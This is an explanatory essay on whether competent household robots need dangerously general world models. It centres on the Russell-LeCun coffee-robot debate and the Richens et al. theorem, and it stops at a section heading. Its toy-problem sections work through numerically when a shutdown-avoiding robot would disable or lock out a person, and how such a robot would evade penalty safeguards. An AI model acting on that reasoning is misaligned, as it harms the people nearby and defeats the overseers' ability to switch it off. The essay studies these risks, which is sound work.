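# Does competence at mundane physical tasks require dangerously general world models?

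## What the question asks

Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is a stock example in artificial intelligence research. It has been proposed as a test of general machine intelligence, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun used it in a dispute over whether a coffee-fetching robot would resist shutdown. Both uses involve a disagreement about how much a machine must know to do ordinary physical work. Many people assume that a machine with a modest purpose will have modest abilities. Others worry that everyday physical work is so varied that a machine must be able to make predictions and plans about the world at large to do it well, and that such a machine is dangerous whatever its purpose.

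Making coffee on request may require a robot to have many abilities. The robot has to see a glass carafe that barely shows up on camera, and tell the coffee tin from the tea tin when neither has a label. It has to grip a paper filter differently from a full kettle, put the filter in before the coffee, and add the water before switching on the machine. It also has to cope when the filters have run out, the lid sticks, or there are grounds all over the counter. The person who asked has left most of the request unsaid, such as how strong to make the coffee, which cup to use, and whether the good beans are for guests.

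Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a robot safety laboratory, divide the work of nearly all intelligent robots into four layers: perceiving the surroundings, understanding the situation and the task, planning, and turning the plan into movements that allow for what others nearby are doing. They give a kitchen with a child in it as a hard case. Nobody can list in advance every safe state of that room, and a robot can do harm there without hitting anyone, for example by handing a knife to a toddler.

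How much of this a particular machine needs depends on whether its designers or the machine itself must deal with the variety in its surroundings. A vending machine can make coffee without predicting anything because its designers fixed the positions of the cup, the water and the powder. Alt and colleagues point out that warehouse and port operators have similarly begun to redesign their spaces around what machines do well. A robot in a stranger's kitchen has to deal with the variety itself, because nobody has arranged the room for it.

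### Narrow in what respect?

"Narrow" can describe a machine's goal, its knowledge or its capability. Its goal is what people have built, trained or told it to bring about. Its knowledge is what it can represent or predict about the world. Its capability is what it could bring about if somebody directed it to, whatever its current goal. Calling a coffee robot harmless because its only job is making coffee assumes, without argument, that a machine with a narrow goal also has a narrow capability.

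A system's goal can change while its knowledge and abilities stay the same. A general language model may plan a shopping trip for one user and draft a contract for the next. The goal is therefore a poor guide to how general the system is, and so is a narrow training target. Language models are trained on a single task, predicting words, but doing it well takes so many different abilities that the resulting system is surprisingly general. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) makes this point in *Keep the Future Human*, noting that some people call language models narrow because they are trained on only one task.

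Knowledge can also vary by itself. Imagine two networks that predict the next frame of a video, one trained on traffic cameras and the other on millions of clips from the internet. Both are trained toward the same goal, and both can only produce pictures until somebody connects them to a motor or a keyboard, but the second has learned far more about the world. Driverless cars are a less clear case. A car can only steer, brake and accelerate, however much knowledge it has. Aguirre writes that driving is nominally a narrow task, but that doing it reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the real world.

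A machine's capability often depends on what people attach to it. A language model with a web browser and a bank login can do more than the same model without them, even though its weights (the numbers set during training) and its instructions are the same. Giving a machine an ambitious goal doesn't make it more capable, so a robot vacuum told to look after its owner's grandmother can still only clean floors.

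### Policies, world models and planning

Zhihui Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a robot's situation as a loop. At each moment *t*, the robot can see only part of the state of its surroundings, since the cupboards are shut. It receives an observation *o*ₜ, such as a camera image, and carries out an action *a*ₜ. Its history *h*ₜ is everything it has observed and done up to that point. It also has a task, *g*.

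A policy is the rule or network that turns what the robot has observed into its next action. It is written π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *g*), the probability of each possible action *a*ₜ given the history *h*ₜ and the task *g*.

A world model is any part of a system that predicts how the system's surroundings will change, given its actions. One common form is *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the probability of the next observation given the history and the current action, such as what the camera will probably show next if the arm tilts the kettle now. Zhu uses the term more widely, for any learned representation of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. But including actions matters for safety, because a predictor that leaves them out averages over whatever the people in its training videos did, which limits its use for choosing between actions. Many world models compress the history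 into a short list of numbers and predict how the list will change, rather than predicting images. A world model can also cover something as small as one kitchen drawer.

Planning means choosing actions by comparing their predicted results over several steps. In one standard method, the software runs many candidate sequences of *H* actions through the world model, where *H* is called the horizon, and scores each sequence by how close its predicted outcome is to the goal. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, looks again, and repeats the search. Pouring water needs a horizon of seconds, whereas stealing money or evading a supervisor may need one of days or months.

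Builders can also produce a policy without training any part of it to predict. In behaviour cloning, they record people operating the robot, then adjust the network until it gives high probability to the movements those people made. Formally, they maximise the sum of log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *g*) over the recordings, which has no term for predicting what happens next. The network may still acquire predictive knowledge because it helps in selecting movements. If a researcher can recover predictions from the policy, it contains an implicit world model. Language models may acquire one in a similar way, from text full of events and their consequences, though Zhu cautions that a model can produce plausible sequences and still predict badly after an unfamiliar intervention or over a long stretch of time. A policy may also contain an implicit world model without using it to plan, because it may never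 compare two courses of action.

Transfer is better performance on one task, object, place or robot body because of training on another. For example, practice in forty kitchens may help a robot in a forty-first, or practice making coffee may help it make tea. An attempt is zero-shot if the system has had no training on that particular task, place or robot. A generalist agent is a single network trained to act in many tasks or environments. None of these terms specifies how widely a skill transfers, and success in the forty-first kitchen is hardly any evidence about whether the system can write a fraudulent email.

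Two designs for robot software recur in current research. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. Builders usually start with a vision-language model, a network trained on text and images that answers in text. This early training on broad data is called pretraining. They then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on data for the job, here recordings of robots at work. In RT-2 and OpenVLA, two well-known examples, the network outputs movements as a string of symbols, much as a language model outputs words. One movement of a robot arm may take only seven numbers, six for the position and angle of the hand and one for the gripper. The VLA inherits what the vision-language model learned about objects and words, but it is still a policy, and its standard training doesn't explicitly require it to predict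 what would happen if the arm did something else.

A world action model learns to predict future images of the scene together with the movements that go with them. It may choose a movement and predict the resulting view, or predict the view that should come next and then infer which movement leads there. Both approaches factor the same joint probability, *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *g*). These models are attractive partly because each image gives them hundreds of thousands of numbers to learn to predict, while a movement gives them only seven. Some generate the future images while the robot is working. Zhu explains that others skip the images at that stage and output movements directly, so prediction shapes the network during training but plays no visible part afterwards. Calling a model a world action model therefore doesn't establish that the robot using it plans.

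### What would make a world model dangerous

A world model can be very broad and still harmless, so we need a more specific criterion for danger than breadth. The leading AI companies' published safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* quantifies severity by including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

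Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, for helping with cyberattacks, and for manipulation, meaning changing people's beliefs and behaviour rather than handling objects. It also has thresholds for accelerating or automating AI research. At a lower level, the company tracks situational awareness, which is a model's ability to find out and use facts about the setting it runs in, and stealth, which is its ability to get round basic oversight. OpenAI covers many of the same risks and grades the risk of losing control of a model by its autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential for unauthorised action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for systems that combine access to sensitive assets with a moderate capacity for independent, goal-directed work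 and subterfuge. It also names robotics, but as a field of research that AI might automate, alongside energy and weapons development.

None of these three companies sets a threshold for dexterity. OpenAI's highest biological tier does include a model that can run the equipment to make a pathogen with no human help, and its definition of lost control extends to conduct that would count as assault or theft if a person did it. But the abilities on the three companies' lists mostly concern people, computers, scientific expertise and the system's own circumstances. A model that predicts how cloth folds may be broad enough to cover every fabric, wet or dry, in any light, and still contain nothing about passwords or supervisors. A system is dangerously general if it can model and plan over people, computers, institutions and its own situation well enough to cause large-scale harm.

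The companies wrote these thresholds for the general models they train themselves, so the absence of dexterity from the thresholds is weak evidence that dexterity is safe. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory, and OpenAI says the same of most of its loss-of-control tiers. Alt and colleagues argue that capable robots bring large dangers, including drones in the hands of terrorists, robots that build more robots, and armies so automated that a coup needs the consent of only a few people. They are right to worry, but several of these dangers require very little breadth in each machine, because a malicious owner could cause them with a large enough fleet of narrow machines. The worry about world models is instead that a machine learning to do housework would also learn enough about people and institutions to work against them.

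Aguirre gives a simpler account, in which risk comes from the combination of autonomy (acting in complex ways without much oversight), generality (a wide scope, including tasks nobody deliberately trained the system for) and intelligence (matching human experts at what the system does best). Aguirre proposes regulation that gets stricter with each property that is strong, and cites driverless cars as strongly autonomous but not strongly general. A household robot that works unsupervised is already autonomous, so the question is whether becoming skilled at its tasks also makes it general. Aguirre also warns that pushing very hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, which is close to what people worried about coffee robots believe, though a particular robot may not follow this tendency.

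### Three meanings of "require"

The claim that housework requires a dangerous world model may mean that housework cannot be done at all without broad ability. This is the necessity claim, and a theorem about competent agents bears on it directly. It is also the easiest claim to refute. One narrow machine that does a job reliably would refute it for that job, while many failed narrow machines would not prove it, because somebody could still build a better one. The claim could also be true of some physical tasks and false of others. Alt and colleagues object to talk of "solving" robotics because, they argue, different kinds of action require different abilities.

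A weaker claim is that narrow methods could do the job, but broad training is the cheapest way to do it. Recordings of robots with every movement labelled are expensive to collect, while text, photographs and videos are abundant, so builders have good reason to start from a network already trained on them. Such a network may have abilities that kitchen work doesn't require. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that its Astra model, then unreleased, might meet its critical threshold for cyber capability. Zhu lists GPT-6 Astra among the general models that researchers have since tried as robot controllers. If cost is the only reason for broad training, the danger depends on prices and builders' choices, and builders or regulators could choose narrow methods instead.

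The by-product claim is the reverse, that learning to do housework produces broad ability. Many cognitive scientists and roboticists hold some version of the embodiment hypothesis, that a learner acquires certain abilities, such as an intuitive grasp of physics, more efficiently by acting through a body. If that is right, Alt and colleagues suggest, training on physical tasks could markedly improve a model's performance on non-physical ones. They report that people disagree about which comes first, and that some argue physical intelligence is a precondition for general intelligence. Evidence for the by-product claim would have to show that robot training caused gains outside robotics. Skill at chess, for example, would not count if the model had it before the robot training.

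### Four questions for each case

The answer depends on how varied the job is and how reliably the machine does it. Reliability matters because a job that is easy to demonstrate can be hard to do consistently. Aguirre calculates that a 20-step task needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed even half the time. To succeed 19 times in 20, the machine would need roughly 99.7% at each step, unless it can notice its mistakes and recover from them, and unusual situations accumulate during recovery.

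The answer depends on what the system predicts and how far ahead. It might predict an arm's motion over the next tenth of a second, or what its owner will want after breakfast. Only predictions about people and institutions, made far enough ahead to plan against them, come near the published thresholds.

One question is whether the skill carries over to anything outside the job. It would if learning housework also made a system better at programming or persuasion. Better performance in new kitchens shows breadth only within housework.

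When a robot has broad abilities, the question is whether its task requires them or whether its builders used broad pretraining because it was cheaper. The finished robot often looks the same either way. To find out, a researcher can train a similar robot without the broad pretraining and compare the results, or look for a narrower machine that already does the same work.

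## The coffee-fetching robot in argument

In 2019 Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article in *Scientific American* arguing that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun posted it on Facebook, and Stuart Russell and several other researchers argued with him in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the thread.

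Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Russell's short version is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In the thread, he described a toy Markov decision process (MDP), a formal description of an agent's possible situations and actions, the chance of each result, and the rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the best policy includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given the agent any hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

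LeCun replied that the robot would have no further reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, so its owner could switch it off. He said designers would build safeguards into the objective, along with a way to add more when something unforeseen went wrong, much as people shape one another with education and laws. He also argued that even a very intelligent machine could be physically attacked, and that a second machine designed only to stop it would win, given similar computing power. He wrote that Russell's argument would matter only in a world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

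The reply about delivery leaves the incentive in place during the errand, when the person is in the kitchen. On safeguards, Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objective. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, and Russell asked why, if not because clicks were the wrong objective. LeCun thought the episode unremarkable, since people had noticed the bad effects and corrected them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who moderated much of the discussion, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the objectives right, but that Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

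LeCun also argued that the systems of the day could not come up with new strategies in the real world, because engineers trained them in advance to optimise an objective and they then carried out the task without consulting it. They had policies but did not plan. That no longer describes AI in general, since agents built on language models now make new plans while carrying out a task, but it is still a fair description of a robot that only imitates recorded movements.

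### The toy problem in numbers

Suppose the robot fails only if the person in the kitchen stops it, which happens 5% of the time. If it just fetches the coffee, it succeeds 95% of the time. Suppose that disabling the person first removes this risk but takes time and battery, which lowers the chance of success by 1 percentage point. The robot then succeeds 99% of the time, so an agent rewarded only for coffee disables the person. If disabling the person instead lowers the chance of success by 6 points, perhaps because people fight back, the robot succeeds only 94% of the time that way, and the same agent leaves the person alone.

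In general, if the person stops the robot with probability *p* and disabling them lowers the robot's chance of success by *c*, that chance is 1 − *p* when the robot leaves the person alone and 1 − *c* when it disables them. The robot therefore disables the person whenever *c* is less than *p*. Russell's "however small" holds only if *c* is zero.

Zador's objection was in effect about *c*. He argued that a robot that isn't omnipotent takes a considerable risk by attacking people, who may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He compared the killer coffee robot to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, a valid but unnatural solution. Russell replied that pressing the button was optimal in the problem as stated, and that changing the numbers didn't refute it. Both were right, but neither had shown how often real situations resemble the toy problem. Alex Turner, who later proved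 theorems about when power-seeking is optimal, makes this complaint in a *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, arguing that the participants should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that training produces it. The value of *c* also depends on the robot, because a stronger or cleverer machine can disable people at less risk to the errand.

With the person removed from its model and the real kitchen unchanged, the robot predicts a 100% chance of success if it just fetches the coffee and a 99% chance if it first presses a button that seems only to waste effort. It therefore doesn't press the button, and the person still stops it one time in twenty. If the person is restored to the model and the button is removed, the robot can predict the interruption but can't prevent it.

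| Situation | Predicted success, fetching only | Predicted success, disabling the person first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling costs 0.01 | 95% | 99% | Disable |
| Disabling costs 0.06 | 95% | 94% | Fetch only |
| No person in the robot's model | 100% | 99% | Fetch only |
| No way to disable anyone | 95% | – | Fetch only |

Strictly, the robot only has to lack knowledge of the button's effect, whether or not it has a concept of a person. A robot learning by trial and error could press the button at random, succeed more often afterwards, and keep pressing it without representing people at all. But it would have to disable people many times to learn this, and its owners would probably notice. A robot needs a model that covers people, switches and itself if it is to disable somebody the first time because that person might otherwise soon switch it off. So Russell's conclusion depends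 on a premise about capability as well as one about goals, and the toy problem doesn't show that learning to fetch coffee would give a robot that capability.

LeCun's safeguards work in the toy problem too. If a delivered coffee is worth 1 and disabling a person carries a penalty of 10, a gain of 0.04 is far too small to justify disabling anyone. But a robot that can lock the person out of the kitchen may get the same 99% chance of success without incurring the penalty. Zador had suggested that an omnipotent robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell answered that researchers also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Designers have to foresee more of these evasions as a robot becomes able to find more of them, so such penalties become less reliable as robots become more capable and the need for safeguards grows.

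The toy agent also has only one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A robot that held its owner's wrist for a minute to finish the coffee would behave as Russell's toy problem predicts, but it would come nowhere near disempowering humanity.

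### Two different coffee robots

*Fetch The Coffee!* (October 2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to defend LeCun better than he had defended himself. It begins with questions that the instruction leaves open and that have to be settled before the robot can fetch the coffee, such as whether it may freeze the coffee to avoid spilling it, and whether downloading a photograph of a cup of coffee would count.

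The post's first example, the "Javan Roomba", is a robot vacuum with a cup holder on top that comes when somebody calls for coffee. Its programmers have settled nearly all of what it does, and its training might settle only a detail such as how close to the person it should stop. It can't freeze the coffee because it has no means of freezing anything, and the worst it is likely to do is scald someone's ankle. The other robot, the "Promethean Servant", has no built-in knowledge of coffee. It can respond to requests to fetch the coffee, ask Sandra whether the two o'clock meeting is still on, or cure Alzheimer's disease, and it has to work out what each one involves from general knowledge of language, objects and people.

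Russell's example, according to the post, is persuasive because it conflates these two machines. A toy MDP describes something like the Javan Roomba, for which "kill a human" is just Button A, and a death would resemble an accident with factory machinery. The English labels make readers imagine the Servant. But a Servant that can infer that coffee should arrive unfrozen, and without a detour through Timbuktu, would have to make a serious mistake to think the errand had succeeded if somebody died. It may therefore be hard to build a machine with that much understanding without getting some safeguards automatically.

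One commenter answered that the Javan Roomba is safe because people can consider everything it might do before they turn it on and can put it somewhere they have checked, not merely because its knowledge is hard-coded. In a room with a pressure plate that launches nuclear missiles, it would be very dangerous. The risk grows as the robot gets more freedom to act in ways, or move into places, that nobody has evaluated. A useful household robot is between the post's two machines on this measure. It may understand far less than the Servant, but nobody can check in advance everything it might do with two arms.

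The same commenter argued that understanding a request doesn't guarantee the right goal. The Servant's goal is some approximation of satisfying requests, so it might serve coffee perfectly upstairs while breeding creatures in the basement whose requests are easier to satisfy. Another commenter imagined a robot trained on people's ratings of its deliveries. It learns to avoid spills because the raters penalised them, but it never had the chance in training to deliver faster by killing someone, so it learns no aversion to that. The post's author thought this robot was more like an undertested driverless car than a threat to the world.

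Thorstad provides some evidence that safeguards come with broad knowledge. Russell described a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours to run more trials. Thorstad gave this case to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected the plan and gave the obvious moral reasons. This is good evidence that a system with broad knowledge of people can also identify what they would object to, but weaker evidence about what such a system would do while pursuing a reward, which was the commenters' worry.

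A commenter who took Russell's side conceded that the argument assumes the agent's model contains the relevant facts. The commenter thought the conclusion followed, given that assumption and an agent able to compute a far-sighted optimal policy. The author replied that the argument depended heavily on the assumption.

### Coffee as a test of general intelligence

Other people have used coffee-making to argue that the job itself demands broad intelligence. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told a Brazilian technology magazine in 2007 that no robot would ever make a cup of coffee. *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) is a blog post that quotes the interview at length and gives his reasons. In his view, people spend the first 10 or 20 years of their lives learning what the job takes, including how to walk through a house, open doors, go back after a wrong turn and recognise a coffee machine. He thought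 a computer would have to learn all of this too, because nobody could program it.

Wozniak conflates learning with problem-solving, according to the blog post. A visitor can find the kitchen in an unfamiliar house in seconds, and most of the years of learning before that went into basic skills such as walking, which engineers might be able to program directly. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess without going through Kasparov's education. The objection is a good one, because people learn to make coffee along with everything else, so the time they spend learning is little evidence of how much a machine would need to know to do only that.

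The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* describes how J. Storrs Hall turned the remark into a test at a meeting on artificial general intelligence at the University of Tennessee. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home whose owner has no connection with the project. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Hall thought that a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. For a machine, the main difficulty would be coordinating vision, speech, movement and planning when nobody has set the problem up in advance.

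Hall's case for the test is partly economic. Engineers could hand-code most of the skills, but building a coffee maker into the robot would be much cheaper. The only economical reason to take on the task as stated, Hall argued, is to build a robot that can learn any similar domestic chore. This argument concerns the cheapest way to make a versatile product, so it doesn't show that making coffee requires general ability. A team with enough money could pass the test without general ability by training a robot for this one job.

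Even Hall's version of generality extends only to "any similar domestic chore". In another piece for the Foresight Institute, Hall calls the test a matter of competence with tools and treats it as a small part of a test that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the share of human jobs machines could do acceptably, using a list that included housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer. Hall notes that the cleaner's job alone includes the coffee test. So a robot could pass Hall's test and still fail at most of the jobs that involve the institutions and computers a dangerous system would have to understand.

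People who watch a robot make coffee are likely to overestimate what else it can do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, known for robots without internal models of the world, warns in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that people who see a machine perform a task credit it with the general competence of a person who could do the same. A person who can make coffee in a stranger's house can nearly always hold a conversation, read a bank statement and tell a lie, but we can't infer any of these abilities from a robot's success at the same task. Brooks adds that people often supply some of the intelligence themselves. The owner of a robot vacuum picks it up by the handle when it gets stuck, and one retailer's checkout-free supermarkets relied on remote workers who watched videos of customers to see what they had taken.

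Brooks warns against inferring general competence from a performance, but his remarks about open environments suggest that reliable work in them does require general abilities. Drivers deal with tumbleweed, blizzards and sheets of loose polystyrene using abilities that have little to do with driving. A machine without those abilities needs training for each rare event, unless its operators limit where it works. The same would apply to kitchens, so years of reliable work in thousands of unprepared kitchens would be better evidence of general abilities than a single success. Inferring a lack of ability from failure is also unsafe. In the same essay, Brooks denied that language models can reason at all, which has not held up.

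### Broad knowledge for a bounded job

Even if housework did require broad knowledge, the robot might still be safe. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite it to show that a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal, but Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the goal might equally well be modest, limited in scope and duration.

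Drexler's main example is machine translation. Perfect translation would require knowledge of sport, chemistry, human motives and cultural references, because texts mention all of them. Google had already gone some way towards this with a 278-million-parameter network that handled 12 language pairs. Its internal representations of sentences with the same meaning clustered together, whatever the language. But the system only takes in one string of text and puts out another. Drexler argues that pursuing long-term subgoals in such a task would waste resources, and that training can remove planning and modelling that don't serve the task. He expects broad knowledge to be harmless in itself when applied to tasks from driving cars to designing a city's transport, but he leaves open how many tasks resemble translation in this respect.

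Like translation, making coffee is a bounded task, and it takes only ten minutes. But the toy problem is also bounded, and the agent in it still disables the person, because the benefit comes before the errand ends. The translator is safer because it only outputs text, and interfering with the people around it would not improve its score on a sentence. A household robot has arms, and its success depends on what people nearby do. Its safety would have to come from limits on what it can do or what its model covers, or from how training shaped its goals, as well as from the shortness of the job.

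LeCun has since argued for specialisation on grounds of performance. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that human intelligence is itself specialised and that AI should be too. It cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem, and negative transfer, in which tasks compete for a network's capacity and training on one makes it worse at another. It also argues that AlphaFold became so good at predicting protein structures because its designers built it for that, and that a different AI should fold laundry.

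This is a reasonable case for separate laundry robots and protein predictors. It is a weaker case against one robot that both folds laundry and makes coffee, since Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure. They also propose a broadly capable system, one that can quickly learn to exceed people at anything people do, and they measure progress by how fast a machine picks up new skills. They expect this to require generic knowledge, learned from unlabelled data, and world models for planning and for zero-shot transfer to new tasks. A coffee robot made this way would specialise only because it was assigned to make coffee, and its owner could retrain it for something else.

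It would also have the parts that Russell's argument needs. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun expects future systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, and so to be safe by construction. One critic, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, applies the coffee argument to LeCun's own design for such a system and contends that some of its drives work directly against human control. In 2019 LeCun could say that nobody had a good design for a machine that devises its own strategies in the real world, but he has tried to supply one in his later work.

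### What separation costs

In Drexler's argument, designers can combine knowledge and goals freely. Beren Millidge (2023) points out in *Orthogonality is expensive* that this flexibility takes a great deal of computation. In a fully separable system, engineers could swap the world model, the planner or the reward function (the part that scores outcomes) without changing the others, but the system would have to plan afresh at every step. Builders therefore often train a policy that acts without planning. A policy trained for one reward may be useless for another. A network trained only on reward learns only what helps to earn that reward, and whatever it didn't learn can't be recovered from it later.

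The revised version of *Orthogonality is expensive* clarifies that people may still be able to build a system for any goal they choose. A system that can switch between arbitrary goals while it runs takes more resources, because it has to keep information that might be useful for other goals. If Millidge is right, a robot trained only to make coffee would tend to know mainly about coffee, so it would be of little use for anything else. This is reassuring for a different reason from Drexler's, because the robot would be safe due to its lack of knowledge.

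A commenter on the revised post noted an important exception. Large pretrained models can already pursue almost any goal a person might plausibly have, because their training data describes people pursuing all of them. Their developers have already paid for this flexibility, so a robotics company that starts from such a model may get it cheaply.

Generality may also be worthwhile for hard tasks. Scott Alexander, reviewing Drexler in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), raises the case of tasks with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler accepts that such tasks may need a fairly complete world model and the ability to learn on the fly, but denies that the resulting system has to be an agent with long-term goals of its own. Alexander wonders whether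 agents might still be easier to train, and whether anyone can separate agency from thought, since animals constantly decide where to look and what to find out next.

A coffee robot has to make some decisions of this kind. If the filters aren't on the counter, it must choose which cupboard to open, and choosing well depends on predicting what it will learn from opening each one. This is planning, but only about cupboards, and a robot could become excellent at it without ever considering who might switch it off. Millidge writes that the important unknown is how steeply the penalty for generality rises across the range of abilities that matter. For housework, that depends on how much of the world is relevant to the job. A robot trained only to make coffee would keep the knowledge that improves its coffee-making, and in a stranger's house this could include a good deal about the stranger.

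## A theorem about what competent agents must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, however it was trained. An observer can work out those predictions from the agent's choices alone. The theorem partly answers Brooks, who had argued that robots can manage without internal models because the world is its own best model. It is the most rigorous support for the claim that competence requires a world model, but whether it applies to a coffee robot depends on what counts as a wide enough range of goals.

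### The maintenance robot

Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair is a fixed series of actions, each of which has to produce the right result before the robot goes on to the next. Reporting the fault is the better choice if the repair is difficult, but the robot should attempt the repair if an engineer is hard to find. A robot that reliably chooses well between the two needs some information about how likely each is to work.

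In the theorem, the environment consists of a finite set of states, such as "standing by the machine with the cover off", and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to each possible next state *s*′ with some probability *P*. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any reasonably accurate estimate of all these probabilities. They assume that the robot can see exactly which state it is in, that the probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

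A goal is a series of sub-goals that the robot has to achieve in order. It has to achieve each one now, at the next step or eventually. The goal's depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals, so a repair with six actions has a depth of 6. If a goal offers alternatives, as the maintenance robot's does, its depth is that of the longest alternative.

The failure rate, δ, compares the robot with the best possible agent in the same environment. If the best possible agent deals with the fault 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem is about agents that stay within some failure rate on every goal up to depth *n*.

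### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Suppose a bolt on the machine comes loose on 30% of pulls, and a researcher wants to find out whether the robot's policy contains this fact. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then loosen the bolt on at most *k* of ten pulls, or raise its right arm and then loosen the bolt on more than *k* of ten pulls. The robot tightens the bolt again each time it comes loose. It can't influence how often that happens, so its only real decision is which arm to raise, which amounts to a bet on whether the bolt will come loose more than *k* times.

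When *k* is 2, the right arm is the better bet, because ten pulls produce more than two successes 62% of the time. When *k* is 3, the left arm is better, because ten pulls produce at most three successes 65% of the time. The best possible robot therefore switches arms when *k* reaches 3, and the researcher divides 3 by 10 to get an estimate of 0.3. This estimate is rough, because the robot would have switched at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. A hundred pulls would narrow that range to about one percentage point.

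An imperfect robot may take the worse bet when the two are close. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch when *k* is 2, 3 or 4, which makes the estimate less precise but still informative. The researcher can recover the whole world model without looking inside the robot by asking similar questions about every state, action and result.

### How accurate the model has to be

If *P̂* is the researcher's estimate of a probability *P*, the theorem guarantees that

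|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The possible error shrinks as the robot copes with deeper goals or fails less often. Four cases show how much this matters.

| Depth *n* | Failure rate δ | True probability *P* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.0065 |

An error of 1.0 rules nothing out, so moderate success at two-step goals doesn't imply a world model. But for goals with 10,001 sub-goals, even a robot with half the best possible success rate must have an accurate model. Half is a high standard for goals that long. If the robot's shortfall were spread evenly, it could fall short of the best agent by only about 0.007% on each sub-goal. A robot that fell short by 1% on each would almost never succeed when the best agent did.

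*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for imperfect agents that choose each action from the current state and goal alone. If goals can be deep enough, such an agent will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some goal. A robot of this kind can therefore satisfy the theorem's condition up to some depth, but not at every depth.

In the table's last row, the possible error is more than six times the probability. A robot that does very well on goals 50 steps deep could still treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited skill or foresight need to learn only the more common transitions. For a household robot this is both good and bad, since the rare events it may not have learned about could include its owner reaching for the off switch and a toddler running under its arm.

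Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem, about agents that pursue only immediate results. A robot choosing between two buttons to open the door in front of it needs to know which button works more often, but not how often either one works. The proof uses an environment where every action has the same effect. Every choice is then equally good, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't learn the probabilities from the agent's choices. An agent can thus be perfect at immediate goals with no world model. If a programmer has decided the order of the steps in a chore, a robot may need only this kind of competence, because the program already contains the knowledge of how the steps fit together.

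An older and more famous result, the good regulator theorem, doesn't draw this distinction. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970, claiming that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that people dispute whether their paper establishes this. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby proved only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its surroundings as orderly as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. They then counted the fixed response as a model. By that standard, a machine that did the same thing in every state would have a model of its surroundings, even though nobody could use the model to predict anything.

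### An experiment with agents that often fail

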